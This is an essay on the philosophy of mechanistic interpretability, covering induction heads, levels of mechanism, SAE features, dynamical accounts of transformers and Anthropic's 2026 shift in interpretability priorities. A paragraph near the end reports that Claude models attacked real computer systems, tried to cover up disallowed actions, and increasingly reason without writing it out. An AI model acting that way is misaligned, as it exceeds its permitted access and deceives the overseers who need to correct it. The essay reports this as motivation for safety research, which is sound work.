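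Later researchers have revised the account of the components more than the account of the steps. For example, Ahmad and colleagues found counterweights among the supposed backups. *Weights Read and Write Features* also examined two of the labeled types of head by splitting their weights into pieces. In a duplicate-token head, one piece writes the signal that a token is a duplicate, as the label suggests. But when a previous-token head attended from "went" to "John", it relied partly on pieces for "name" and "follow a name", and removing the pieces responsible suppressed the attention. So on this text, the head may be finding a name that happens to come just before "went", like the heads that Kamath and colleagues found in "Aunt Sally".

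### When the heads change and the pattern stays

If different heads can fill the same role, the pattern of roles may be more stable than the heads. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 papers in support, one by Tigges and colleagues (not the Goodfire neuron study) and one by Merullo and colleagues. Together, these papers suggest that circuits' algorithms stay fairly consistent over training, across tasks and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out.

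Catruna and Radoi found something similar in six diffusion models that they had trained separately, three with two layers and three with three layers. Each had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head and four or five induction heads. The index numbers of these heads differed between models, but this means little by itself, because heads in the same layer read the same stream and their outputs are added together, so an engineer could renumber them without changing the model. (Similarly, Wimsatt's amplifiers in a mixed network can be exchanged only within groups that the wiring defines.) The variation in the heads' strength is more informative. The induction heads placed between 25% and 70% of their attention on the answer, yet the arrangement was the same in all six models.

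Gonon and colleagues instead kept the heads and changed the material. They took a transformer trained only on random vectors, froze its internal layers, and replaced the parts that convert data into vectors and back. When they trained only the new parts, the model quickly learned a task with handwritten characters. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that also work with inexact matches. One of these heads translated between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next.

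Levy and Bechtel argue in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* that scientists can explain how a mechanism behaves by describing its pattern of causal connections and leaving out the specifics of its parts. Scientists can then use graph theory, the mathematics of nodes and links, to help work out how any mechanism with that pattern will behave.

In induction, a model marks each position with the token before it, finds the mark that matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. This explains why the model can continue a random sequence that it has never encountered, and the explanation applies whichever heads carry out the steps. It also applies to the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues modified, where the architecture does the marking and only one head is needed.

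However, an abstract pattern won't explain everything about the behaviour. Catruna and Radoi varied how much of the text around a hidden token matched the other copy. Their models gained 2.28 nats with one matching token on each side and 4.29 with two, and further matches added almost nothing. The pattern of marking, matching and copying doesn't predict a limit of two. Explaining the limit requires referring to particular heads, including weaker ones that attend two positions away. Removing one of these weaker heads reduced the gain by only 0.4 to 0.7 nats, compared with about 2 for a head that attends to an immediate neighbour.

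### The same roles, arranged differently

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers who know what every component does may still not know how the mechanism is organized. Their example is a brain region with a left and a right half that helps mice plan movements. While a mouse waits to move, neural activity in both halves predicts what it will do. Each half's role is to maintain the plan, but the halves could be organized in at least three ways. Each might maintain its own activity independently, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other.

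Experimenters distinguished these by silencing the halves separately and together. After they briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern, but after they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that the halves are partly redundant and that each can restore the other, which a description of one half alone would not have revealed.

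In the diffusion models, one early head marks the left neighbour, another marks the right neighbour, and later heads match the marks and copy the answer. We can't infer from these roles whether the later heads need both neighbours to match or only one. To find out, Catruna and Radoi hid a token between X and Y and put two conflicting passages elsewhere in the text. The passage "X A Q" matches on the left and supports A, while "J B Y" matches on the right and supports B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probabilities. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A, so a match on one side is enough to influence the answer.

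The two pathways are not independent. In one three-layer model, induction reduced the loss by 4.73 nats when the other copy came earlier and by 4.85 when it came later. Removing the previous-token head increased the loss by 3.02 nats, and removing the next-token head increased it by 3.30. These increases add up to 6.32 nats, more than induction's entire benefit in either case, because both removals disrupt the same copying step. This violates Wimsatt's fourth condition, so researchers can't measure each head's share of induction by removing the heads one at a time.

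## Are the layers of a network levels of a mechanism?

The parts of a mechanism are often mechanisms themselves, and philosophers call this nesting "levels". People who study neural networks use the word differently. They call the edges that an image network detects in its early layers "low-level" features, and the dogs it detects in its late layers "high-level" features.

Craver, in *Levels*, gives a definition for mechanisms. It compares what some item does with what a whole system does. The item's activity is at a lower level than the system's behaviour exactly when both of these conditions hold:

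- The item is part of the system.
- The item's activity contributes to the system's behaviour, which makes it a component of that behaviour.

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, use the eye as an example of levels of a mechanism, where each step down goes from a thing to its parts. The eye turns light into signals in the optic nerve. The retina is part of the eye, and its conversion of light into nerve activity is part of what the eye does. Rod cells are parts of the retina, and rhodopsin, a light-absorbing protein, is part of each rod.

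The second condition excludes parts that make no difference. Craver imagines a pool player, Eric, whose arm muscles contribute to his team's victory, while his hair is also part of him but doesn't contribute. The same condition should apply to attention heads. The head that Luger and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku helps to measure the width of a line and also joins the two pieces of "1776". Whatever lets it recognize years is part of the head but isn't a component of the mechanism that measures widths.

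### Layer 5 is not inside layer 6

Layers 5 and 6 are both parts of the model, but neither is part of the other. Layer 5 adds to the residual stream, and then layer 6 reads the result. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, discuss how people also confuse processing order with mechanistic levels in neuroscience, where they call the visual area V1 "lower-level" and the area MT "higher-level". MT is downstream of V1, but V1 isn't part of MT. Craver calls this kind of ordering "levels of processing".

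Another version of the definition makes the failure easy to check. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, if we describe an activity as turning an input into an output, its components are the causal steps in between. Layer 6's input is the stream after layer 5 has written to it, so layer 5 comes too early to be one of those steps. It does come between the whole model's input and output. If both layers contribute to some behaviour, both are therefore one level below the model, and neither is below the other. (A block made of layers 1 to 6 would have layer 5 as a part, but then layer 6 is a part of that block too.)

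An image network may detect wheels in one layer and cars in a later one. The wheel detector sends a signal to the car detector but isn't part of it. The layers are easy to mistake for levels of a mechanism because the contents of features can be related as part to whole, as a wheel is to a car.

"High-level" can also mean abstract. Potochnik, in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*, points out that abstractness belongs to representations, not to the things they represent, and that people can describe things of any size more or less abstractly. Abstractness doesn't have to increase with depth either. In the Dallas example, the path through the model ends with "say Austin", which concerns a single word and is more specific than "say a capital".

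### From a repeated phrase to a multiplication

Induction (continuing "A B C A" with "B") does have levels in Craver's sense. The table shows one branch of the hierarchy from top to bottom, and the part in each row is the whole in the next.

| Whole, and what it does | Part, and what it does |
|---|---|
| The model continues "A B C A" with "B" | The induction circuit marks each position with the previous token, finds the matching mark and copies the token there |
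| The circuit marks, matches and copies | The induction head attends from the second A to B and copies B |
| The head attends and copies | Its query-key half scores each position |
| The query-key half gives B's position a score of 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 | One multiplication supplies the 3 |

The first row is a step down only if the circuit leaves out something that contributes to the continuation. Povich and Craver distinguish the relation between a whole and one of its parts from the relation between a whole and *all* its parts working together. The second relation holds between two descriptions of the same thing. If the circuit included every contributor, the circuit working and the model continuing the phrase would be the same thing. Published circuits usually leave some contributors out, so in practice the circuit is a large part of the whole.

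The second row is a clear case of part and whole. The circuit also has a previous-token head, which is in an earlier layer than the induction head, but both heads are one level below the circuit. The next level down from the induction head consists of its own parts, none of which are in the earlier layer.

In the last row, the activity is easier to identify than the entity. Multiplying 3 by 1 is a stage of computing the score, but Craver's definition also requires that some part of the query-key half do the multiplying. A circuit on the chip physically does it, but that circuit serves every head and isn't part of this one. A single weight is a poor candidate, because the scores depend only on the query and key matrices taken together. The hierarchy is therefore well defined down to the query-key half. Below that, researchers take the arithmetic as given, and their explanations bottom out.

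This hierarchy also applies only to induction. Povich and Craver say that it makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus, a region of the brain, is at a higher or lower level than a horse, because neither is part of the other and they don't belong to the same mechanism. The same is true of an induction head in GPT-2 and a neuron for Colorado in another model.

### Is a feature made of neurons?

Dictionary features are harder to place. One feature typically depends on many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. A layer with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose that an SAE trained on the neurons' activations, a₁ and a₂, has learned the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). If the activations are 1 and 2, the feature values are

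f₁ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2

f₂ = −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1

Sharing neurons doesn't prevent the features from being wholes with neurons as parts, just as one person can sit on several committees and be part of each. A whole can also cross the boundaries of familiar objects. Craver's example is the synapse, which consists of a piece of one nerve cell, a piece of another and the gap between them. These form a single component because they work together to pass on a signal.

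The real obstacle is that the calculation works equally well in reverse:

a₁ = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1

a₂ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

If the first pair of equations showed that features are made of neurons, this pair would show that neurons are made of features. Two things can't each be a proper part of the other, so the two lists of numbers are better understood as descriptions of one state in different coordinates. Real SAEs redescribe the state only approximately, because they leave out some of the activation.

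A single feature value contains less information than the full list. For example, f₁ = 2 also occurs when the activations are 2.5 and 0. Philosophers call the relation between the activations and the feature value realization. It holds between two properties of one object when the realized property can't change unless the realizing one does, though the realizing property can change while the realized one stays the same. Here the layer has the property of being at f₁ = 2, and a particular pair of activations realizes it. This fits the earlier conclusion that directions are properties.

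The distinction affects which arrows belong in a circuit diagram. Craver repeats the philosopher Paul Churchland's example of a cookbook that explained microwave ovens by saying that excited molecules rub together and heat the soup by friction. The soup's temperature consists in the motion of its molecules, so the motion doesn't cause it. Drawing an arrow from a neuron to a feature of the same layer's activations would repeat the cookbook's mistake. An arrow from a neuron in an earlier layer would be fine, since that neuron acts first and can be a cause.

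Researchers can't detect this mistake by intervening. If they change f₁, they must change at least one neuron's activation, and changing either neuron alone changes f₁. The feature and the neurons would seem to pass Craver's mutual manipulability test, but only because the researchers changed the same state each time.

A *group of neurons* can still be a whole with neurons as its parts. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream stands for "Texas", and one neuron adds (1, 1) while another adds (1, −1). Together they add (2, 0), a pure "Texas" vector that neither could add alone. Each neuron's addition is a component of what the group does, but the total is a plain sum, like the current through an ion channel, which Craver gives as an example of an aggregate. For this contribution, the neurons are at a lower level of aggregation than the group, not a lower level of mechanism.

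### Marr's levels and causal abstraction

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can study an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physically carries the algorithm out. In induction, the computation is to predict whatever followed the current token last time, which helps because texts contain repetition. The algorithm is to mark, match and copy, and particular heads running on a chip carry it out. All three descriptions apply to the whole system, so Craver classes Marr's levels as levels of realization. His example is a machine that divides by subtracting logarithms. To divide 8 by 2, it subtracts their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 1, to get 2, which is the logarithm of 4. When the numbers stand for logarithms, the subtraction implements the whole division and is not a part or stage of it. We can also apply Marr's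 levels at each step of a mechanistic hierarchy, for example by asking what a single head computes, how, and with what.

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, relates two causal models of one system. For the Dallas prompt, the high-level model might have three variables, with the city determining the state and the state determining the capital. The low-level model is the network itself. A researcher matches "state" to a set of activations and makes corresponding changes in both models. Setting "state" to California in the high-level model gives "Sacramento", so copying in the matching activations from the Oakland prompt should make the network answer "Sacramento" too. If the results match for all such changes, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network. The two models describe the same run in different amounts of detail, so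 a neuron isn't thereby part of the variable "state". "High-level" also doesn't refer to late layers, since the high-level model's first step, the city, may match activations in an early layer.

### Do levels add anything to composition?

Several philosophers think that even Craver's careful notion of levels should be abandoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bert Leuridan argued in 2012 that the notion is incoherent and may presuppose the idea of a part that it ought to explain. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* tries to answer a related objection, that mutual manipulability relies on a notion of intervention taken from a theory of causation, although the relation between part and whole isn't causal.

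Craver and Bechtel had already explained why experiments on parts look like tests of causes. A mechanism consists of its parts' organized activities, so a change in a part is also a change in the whole. Craver, Glennan and Povich defended the account in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). Povich and Craver credit Harinen and Romero, among others, with the older idea that components are the causal steps between a mechanism's start and its end. This idea suits transformers well, because the architecture specifies every path from input to output. The architecture also specifies which matrices belong to which head, so researchers don't need an experiment to establish that a head is part of the model. Leuridan's worry is more serious for dictionary features, because what is part of what isn't settled in advance and interventions can't settle it.

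Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, object that nature isn't composed uniformly enough to have levels. Tissues consist of cells and the large molecules that hold them together. An ecosystem includes populations of organisms and individual molecules of waste. Mechanists can accept these examples, because they define levels within one mechanism and don't require its components to be of one kind. A transformer's architecture is more uniform than any tissue, but a single circuit in it may include heads, individual neurons and an entire MLP.

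Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, attacks the local version too, by asking what it takes for two things to be at the *same* level. Craver had suggested in 2007 that they must be components of one mechanism, with neither a component of the other. Eronen applies this to the retina:

1. Rods and cones are at the same level, since both help to convert light and neither contains the other.
2. A sodium channel in a rod is also a component of the retina's mechanism, because blocking it changes the conversion, and light changes what it does.
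3. The channel and the cone don't contain each other, so they are at the same level as well.
4. If the rod and the channel are both at the cone's level, they are at the same level as each other. But the channel is part of the rod.

Counting only *direct* components, those that aren't inside another component, avoids the contradiction. But then a sodium channel in a rod is never at the same level as an identical channel in a cone.

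The argument works just as well for induction, with the previous-token head as the cone, the induction head as the rod and the induction head's query-key half as the channel. Craver responds by giving up on defining "same level". He holds that two items can be at different levels if one is a component of the other, and that sameness of level has no meaning beyond that. Eronen objects that if things can be at different levels but never at the same level, this is hardly an account of levels. He would rather discuss composition and scale separately. Neuroscientists seem to manage without the word "level". Eronen searched ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* and found the phrase "cellular level" in fewer than 3.5% of the articles.

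Eronen seems to be right about networks. Every step in the induction table is a claim about composition, and calling the steps "levels" adds nothing to that claim. Scale is separate from composition. In a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions and whose heads work with 128, a head's four matrices contain about 2.1 million weights, while a simple neuron has 8,192 in its input and output vectors. The head is 256 times as large, but the neuron isn't part of it. When interpretability researchers contrast work "at the neuron level" with work "at the head level", they usually mean the kind or size of unit they chose, which doesn't imply that one unit is made of the other.

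Craver still opposes dropping the word "level" altogether. *Defending Levels* (2022) recommends keeping the word's several meanings and stating which one applies, while *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022) considers giving up the word except in a few narrow uses. Either policy would stop people from inferring that an early layer is a part of a late one.

DiFrisco, another critic, agrees that mechanistic levels add nothing to claims about which particular things compose which, but proposes keeping levels and defining them by how fast processes run. This works better for organisms than for a single run of a transformer, because a transformer's specification gives the order of the steps but not their durations. Training is much slower than a single run, but that difference separates learning from computing. It can't put an attention head at a lower level than the circuit it belongs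 to.

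## Could trajectories or processes explain a network better than components?

The accounts of mechanism so far all explain a system by naming its parts, though they disagree about what a part is. Some philosophers doubt that a good explanation must always do this. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argue that scientists can sometimes explain what a system does by describing how its overall state changes, without saying which part does what. John Dupré and Daniel Nicholson make a different claim, that the things we call parts are stable processes. One can accept either view and reject the other, because a system's overall state can change even if its parts are ordinary things, and a mechanism could still have components if those components were processes.

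### A memory with eight resting points

A system's state space contains every state the system could be in, with one dimension for each number needed to describe a state. As the system runs, its state traces a path, called a trajectory, through this space. A fixed point is a state that the system stays in once it gets there. If the system also returns to that state after a small push, the fixed point is an attractor.

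A system with a single number *x* can show this. At each step, the new value is tanh(2*x*), where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The fixed points are 0 and roughly 0.96 and −0.96. Starting from 0.1, *x* becomes 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 as it approaches 0.96. Starting from −0.1, it approaches −0.96. The two outer points are attractors, but 0 isn't, because even a tiny disturbance moves the state away from it. The system can store one bit because a large input moves it from one attractor to the other, while a small disturbance has no lasting effect.

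David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed in 2013 that trained networks can work in much the same way. They studied recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step to compute a new state from the previous state and the current input. They trained one to remember three bits. Each of three input channels occasionally delivered a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep reporting the sign of the latest pulse on each channel. To find out how it did this, they searched for states that barely changed from one step to the next, then approximated the network near each of them by a linear system to see which small changes to the state shrank and which grew.

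They found eight attractors, one for each combination of three bits, with saddle points between them. Saddle points draw the state in from most directions but let it escape along a few, and the state passed near them when a pulse flipped a bit. The attractors and saddle points explain, without reference to any individual unit, why the network can hold a memory indefinitely, why noise doesn't erase it, and which route the state takes when the memory changes.

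### Two wagging fingers

Philosophers have argued most about an example from human movement. If people move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at some point they switch involuntarily to moving them in mirror image. In 1985, Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with one variable, the phase difference φ between the fingers, which is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement:

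dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The ratio of *b* to *a* falls as the fingers speed up. A small deviation from parallel movement changes at a rate of (*a* − 4*b*) times its size. With *a* fixed at 1, the rate is −3 at *b* = 1, so deviations die away quickly. At *b* = 0.3 it is −0.2, and recovery takes fifteen times as long. At *b* = 0.2 it is +0.2, so deviations grow and the fingers leave the parallel pattern. Mirror-image movement is an attractor at all three values of *b*.

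David Kaplan and Carl Craver replied in 2011 that this equation doesn't explain the switch. In their view, a dynamical model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organization in the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the components. Nothing in the equation refers to nerves or muscles, so they regard it as a compact description of the behaviour, which neuroscientists still have to explain.

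Defenders of dynamical explanation answer that the equation does more than summarize the data, because it predicts that parallel movement will take longer to recover from a nudge as the switch approaches. Experimenters confirmed this prediction. The same switch occurs when two people each swing a leg while watching the other. They share no nerves or muscles, so an account of the wiring in one body would miss what the two cases have in common. Silberstein and Chemero added in 2013 that mechanists rely on decomposition and localization, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. Mechanists must then either stretch the word "mechanism" to cover these explanations or accept that there are exceptions.

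The two-person experiment is good evidence that the equation explains something, but weaker evidence that an explanation can do without parts. This one still involves two limbs and something that couples them, and the coupling stops if both people close their eyes. Levy and Bechtel would probably call the equation an abstract description of a mechanism's organization. The remaining disagreement, about how much detail a description can omit and still count as mechanistic, is fairly narrow. For each dynamical study of a transformer, we can ask whether it leaves out the components altogether or describes what they do together.

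### Thirty-two steps with different rules

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so one can treat the layer number as time and the stream as a moving state. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream at the last token of 1,000 passages, before each attention block and each MLP, which gave 64 steps per passage. Each coordinate's value correlated strongly from one step to the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. They found this surprising because the stream has no privileged basis. But every block adds to the existing stream, so if the additions are fairly small, successive values will be similar in any basis.

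To look for attractors, Fernando and Guitchounts found the two directions along which the streams varied most, replaced the stream with various points in that plane, and let the remaining layers run. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream moved back towards its usual path. After replacements at layer 0, it often ended up far away. They locate the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but these results fit the middle layers better. They tested only one prompt and acknowledge that such large changes may not show how a model responds to subtler ones.

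"Attractor-like" is a sensible hedge. An attractor is a state that a system approaches when it applies the same rule repeatedly, as Sussillo and Barak's network did. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so layer 6 may change a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged. The model also stops after 32 layers, whether or not the residual stream has settled.

If the stream does reliably recover, we would still want to know what brings it back. In several cases, researchers traced self-repair after ablation to normalization, backup heads or counterweights. Similarly, the mice that Hu and colleagues discuss recovered their planned activity. That recovery was a feature of the trajectory, but it was explained by the coupling between two halves of a brain region.

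### How many directions get through?

In a more detailed follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed a Jacobian, the kind of table behind the J-lens, for every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Multiplying these tables together shows what a small change at the bottom of a model becomes by the time it reaches the top.

They summarized each result by its effective rank, which measures how many directions carry most of the change. If σᵢ is the factor by which the layers stretch or shrink a change along direction *i*, then

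pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Llama's stream has 4,096 dimensions, but the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions survive through all the layers. This is too strong, because effective rank also falls when some directions come through much weaker than others. If two directions have factors of 3 and 1, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is about 1.4, yet both get through, and the weaker one can still affect whatever component reads it.

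OLMo's developers had published its initial random weights, so the two researchers could check how much of this compression comes from training. In the untrained model, the effective rank was about 4,006 for the last layer and 326 for all the layers together. Training reduced the figure for all the layers to about 42. Stacking layers compresses changes even when the weights are random, and training compresses them about eight times further. Most of the compression in the trained models depends on one-way influences, where a change along one direction produces a change along another but not the reverse. Removing these influences from Llama's tables raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4.

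Nobody would discover these facts about the whole model by examining one head at a time. But a layer's Jacobian is the combined effect of the layer's heads and neurons, plus the stream that passes through unchanged, so finding the source of a particular one-way influence means going back to those components. The measurements also leave out much of what heads do. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token at a time, so every head could attend only to that token, with an attention weight of 1. The query and key matrices then make no difference, and induction can't happen.

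There is a more general reason why a trajectory can't replace an account of the components. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) uses the stream's path to study mistakes in reasoning, but finds that the motion from layer to layer doesn't fully determine the computation. For example, if the two heads that took the stream from (0, 0) to (2, 1) in different ways are in the same layer, the trajectory is the same on both prompts, but each head's contribution differs between the prompts, and so does the effect of removing one of them.

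### Tokens that attract one another

Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues, in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), also treat depth as time, but follow all token positions together. In their model, the stream at each position is a particle on the surface of a sphere. Attention pulls each particle towards the others, and normalization keeps it on the surface.

If two particles start 90 degrees apart on a circle and every matrix in the attention head leaves vectors unchanged, each particle's dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with the other. The attention weights are therefore about 0.73 and 0.27. Adding the weighted average to each particle and rescaling the result to length 1 turns the particle about 9 degrees towards the other. The gap shrinks to 72 degrees after one step and 52 after two. The closer the particles get, the more they attend to each other. Geshkovski and colleagues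 proved that in simple cases like this one, almost any starting arrangement eventually collapses into a single cluster. Before that, the particles may form several clusters that last a long time.

The proofs assume that every layer has the same weights and leave out the MLPs. In a real network, the positions can't all merge completely, since the network would then make the same prediction after every word. The mathematical model is useful because it shows a tendency of attention that holds for a wide range of inputs and doesn't depend on what any particular head has learned.

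This explanation still has parts. The particles are entities, and Machamer, Darden and Craver list attracting among the activities in molecular biology. The query, key and value matrices in the general equation determine how each particle moves. Geshkovski and colleagues have simplified the attention mechanism, much as physicists simplify a gas by treating its molecules as points.

### Beliefs in a triangle

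Other work derives the shape of a model's states from the data instead of from the network. Suppose a hidden machine is in state A or B. It prints a 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and after each symbol it changes state with probability 0.1. An ideal observer who starts undecided gives A a probability of 0.74 after seeing one 0, and 0.84 after two. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they contain everything in the past symbols that helps to predict the next one.

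If the machine has three hidden states, the belief state is three probabilities that add up to one, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point. For some machines, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Adam Shai and colleagues, in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), trained a small transformer to predict the output of such a machine. They recorded the final residual stream at every position and looked for a flat projection that matched the belief states. The projection they found closely resembled the predicted fractal.

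Of all these studies, this one comes closest to explaining something without components. The fractal follows from the statistics of the data and the rules of probability, so the same account would apply to any network that predicts the data well enough to keep track of the beliefs. In Marr's terms, it explains what the network computes and why, but not how. The path through the triangle is real, but picturing it as a moving point is misleading about how the network works, because one point on the path doesn't cause the next. In a recurrent network, each state produces the next. A transformer has no such loop except through the token it produces, so it has to work out each belief again from what its heads read at earlier positions.

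Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that attention carries out a constrained version of the belief update, processing the past symbols in parallel. They could predict the resulting shapes from what attention can compute, including details they could not have predicted from the observer's beliefs alone.

We also don't know how far the result extends to ordinary language models, because nobody knows what hidden machine produces English. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a pretrained model for groups of SAE features whose activations fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A group may have this shape even if the model isn't representing a mixture of possibilities, for example when each feature covers a different range of one variable. Only one group passed both of the study's tests, which checked whether positions in the shape predict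 better than the best single feature and whether moving the state changes the output as expected.

### What stays the same in a network?

Dupré and Nicholson's challenge would apply even if everyone agreed that networks have components. In their 2018 manifesto, they argue that biologists mistake stable processes for things. An organism constantly replaces its matter, changes form over its life cycle, and depends on other organisms to stay alive. It persists as a whirlpool does, through continuous activity, and soon falls apart if that activity stops. On this view, biologists have to explain both why an organism changes and why it stays the same. Machamer and colleagues argued in 2000 that every known activity in molecular biology is the activity of some entity, but this won't persuade someone who thinks that entities are themselves slower activities.

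Whether anything in a network persists as a thing depends on when we look.

A model's weights don't change while people use it. An attention head has the same four matrices for every prompt, and it needs no activity to maintain them. In the network as specified, a weight is just a fixed number, so it is a very good example of something that isn't a process. A process ontologist could point out that the memory chips holding the weights do need activity to maintain them, though this is a fact about the chips and not the network. Most of these chips store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so they have to read and rewrite it many times a second.

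Activations are much closer to what Dupré and Nicholson have in mind. The stream at each position exists for one pass, changes at every layer, and is gone afterwards, even if the software stores keys and values computed from it. Mechanists can call the stream an entity, though a very short-lived one, because the minimal definition doesn't require parts to last. But patching replaces a head's output in one run with the same head's output from another, so mechanists also need something that stays the same between runs, and the weights provide it.

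During training, the weights change at every step, and the roles of components may change too. The neuron that Cammarata watched began by detecting "iy" and ended up detecting "do it yourself". It kept its place in the architecture while its weights and role changed. In other cases, an algorithm stays recognizable while different heads take over its steps.

Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removed a ten-thousandth of each weight per step and nothing opposed it, a weight would fall to about 37% of its value after 10,000 steps. An induction head's matrices can therefore stay the same size during training only because the rest of the training procedure restores what the decay removes, which it does because induction reduces the loss. So a stable head in a model that is still training is a balance between two opposing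 changes, much as Dupré and Nicholson describe a living cell. Once training ends, the weights are simply stored and no longer depend on this balance.

None of this seems to go beyond what entities and activities can express. A mechanist can describe the same facts by treating the weights as passive parts that one activity shrinks and another restores. On either description, the head should fade if the training data stop containing repeated sequences. The process view is useful because it makes it more natural to ask why a head survives training, while a researcher who thinks of heads as things might only ask how it formed. But this usefulness isn't evidence that heads are processes.

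On the process view, it is also hard to say when a process at one time is the same one as at another. On one informal picture, circuits compete during training, and the ones that reduce the loss survive. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, set out to develop this picture but came to think that it takes for granted the hard part, which is defining a circuit. Its predictions depend on exactly what a circuit is, and the obvious definitions don't seem to be consistent. The essay suggests working backwards, by looking for whatever training selects together and counting that as one circuit.

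One could also explain training without following any part. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls for a "learning mechanics", which would treat training as a model's movement through the space of its possible weights and predict overall quantities such as the loss. This approach is fully dynamical, because the same learning rule applies at every step. Its proponents don't expect it to replace the study of components. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to support the other.

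### A change of plan at Anthropic

Interpretability researchers have begun to put less effort into full decomposition, which might suggest that they have lost confidence in components. On December 3, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had changed its focus over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing a model's cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

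Anthropic had already published a method that describes a model's state without dividing it into components. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate its activations into English and back:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
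2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that the vector came from, reads the paragraphs and produces a vector.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the second vector closer to the first.

Like an SAE, this method compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but its code is text rather than a list of dictionary features. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalizing the verbalizer when its text departs too far from normal language.

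They tested the method on a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, the text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had already planned its rhyme. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the text, turned both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's stream. When the added difference was scaled up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

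The method also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translated activations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. But the translations often contain false details. If a passage mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the translation may name a king who isn't in the passage. Themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

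A sentence such as "the model plans to end with *rabbit*" describes a state, mostly its content. It doesn't identify the heads and neurons that produced the plan or the ones that will use it, so the method doesn't offer a rival list of parts. The description can still be true and useful, just as a doctor can act on knowing that a patient has a fever without knowing which cells raised the temperature.

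Lindsey's reasons for the change have little to do with what networks consist of. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone has to investigate why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it may become harder to catch trouble by reading what they write. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gave practical reasons for the Google DeepMind team's earlier move. These would be good reasons even if every network had a perfect parts list that would take another ten years to compile, so the change in priorities isn't evidence that networks lack parts.

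Anthropic's change of aim is some evidence that full decomposition is difficult. If it had been advancing quickly, Anthropic might have found it useful for the same investigations and kept it as the main aim. But slow progress could mean that networks have no clean parts, that they have too many, or that researchers have been looking for the wrong ones. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, done in Anthropic's fellows programme and published only weeks before the announcement, is a reason to take the last possibility seriously.
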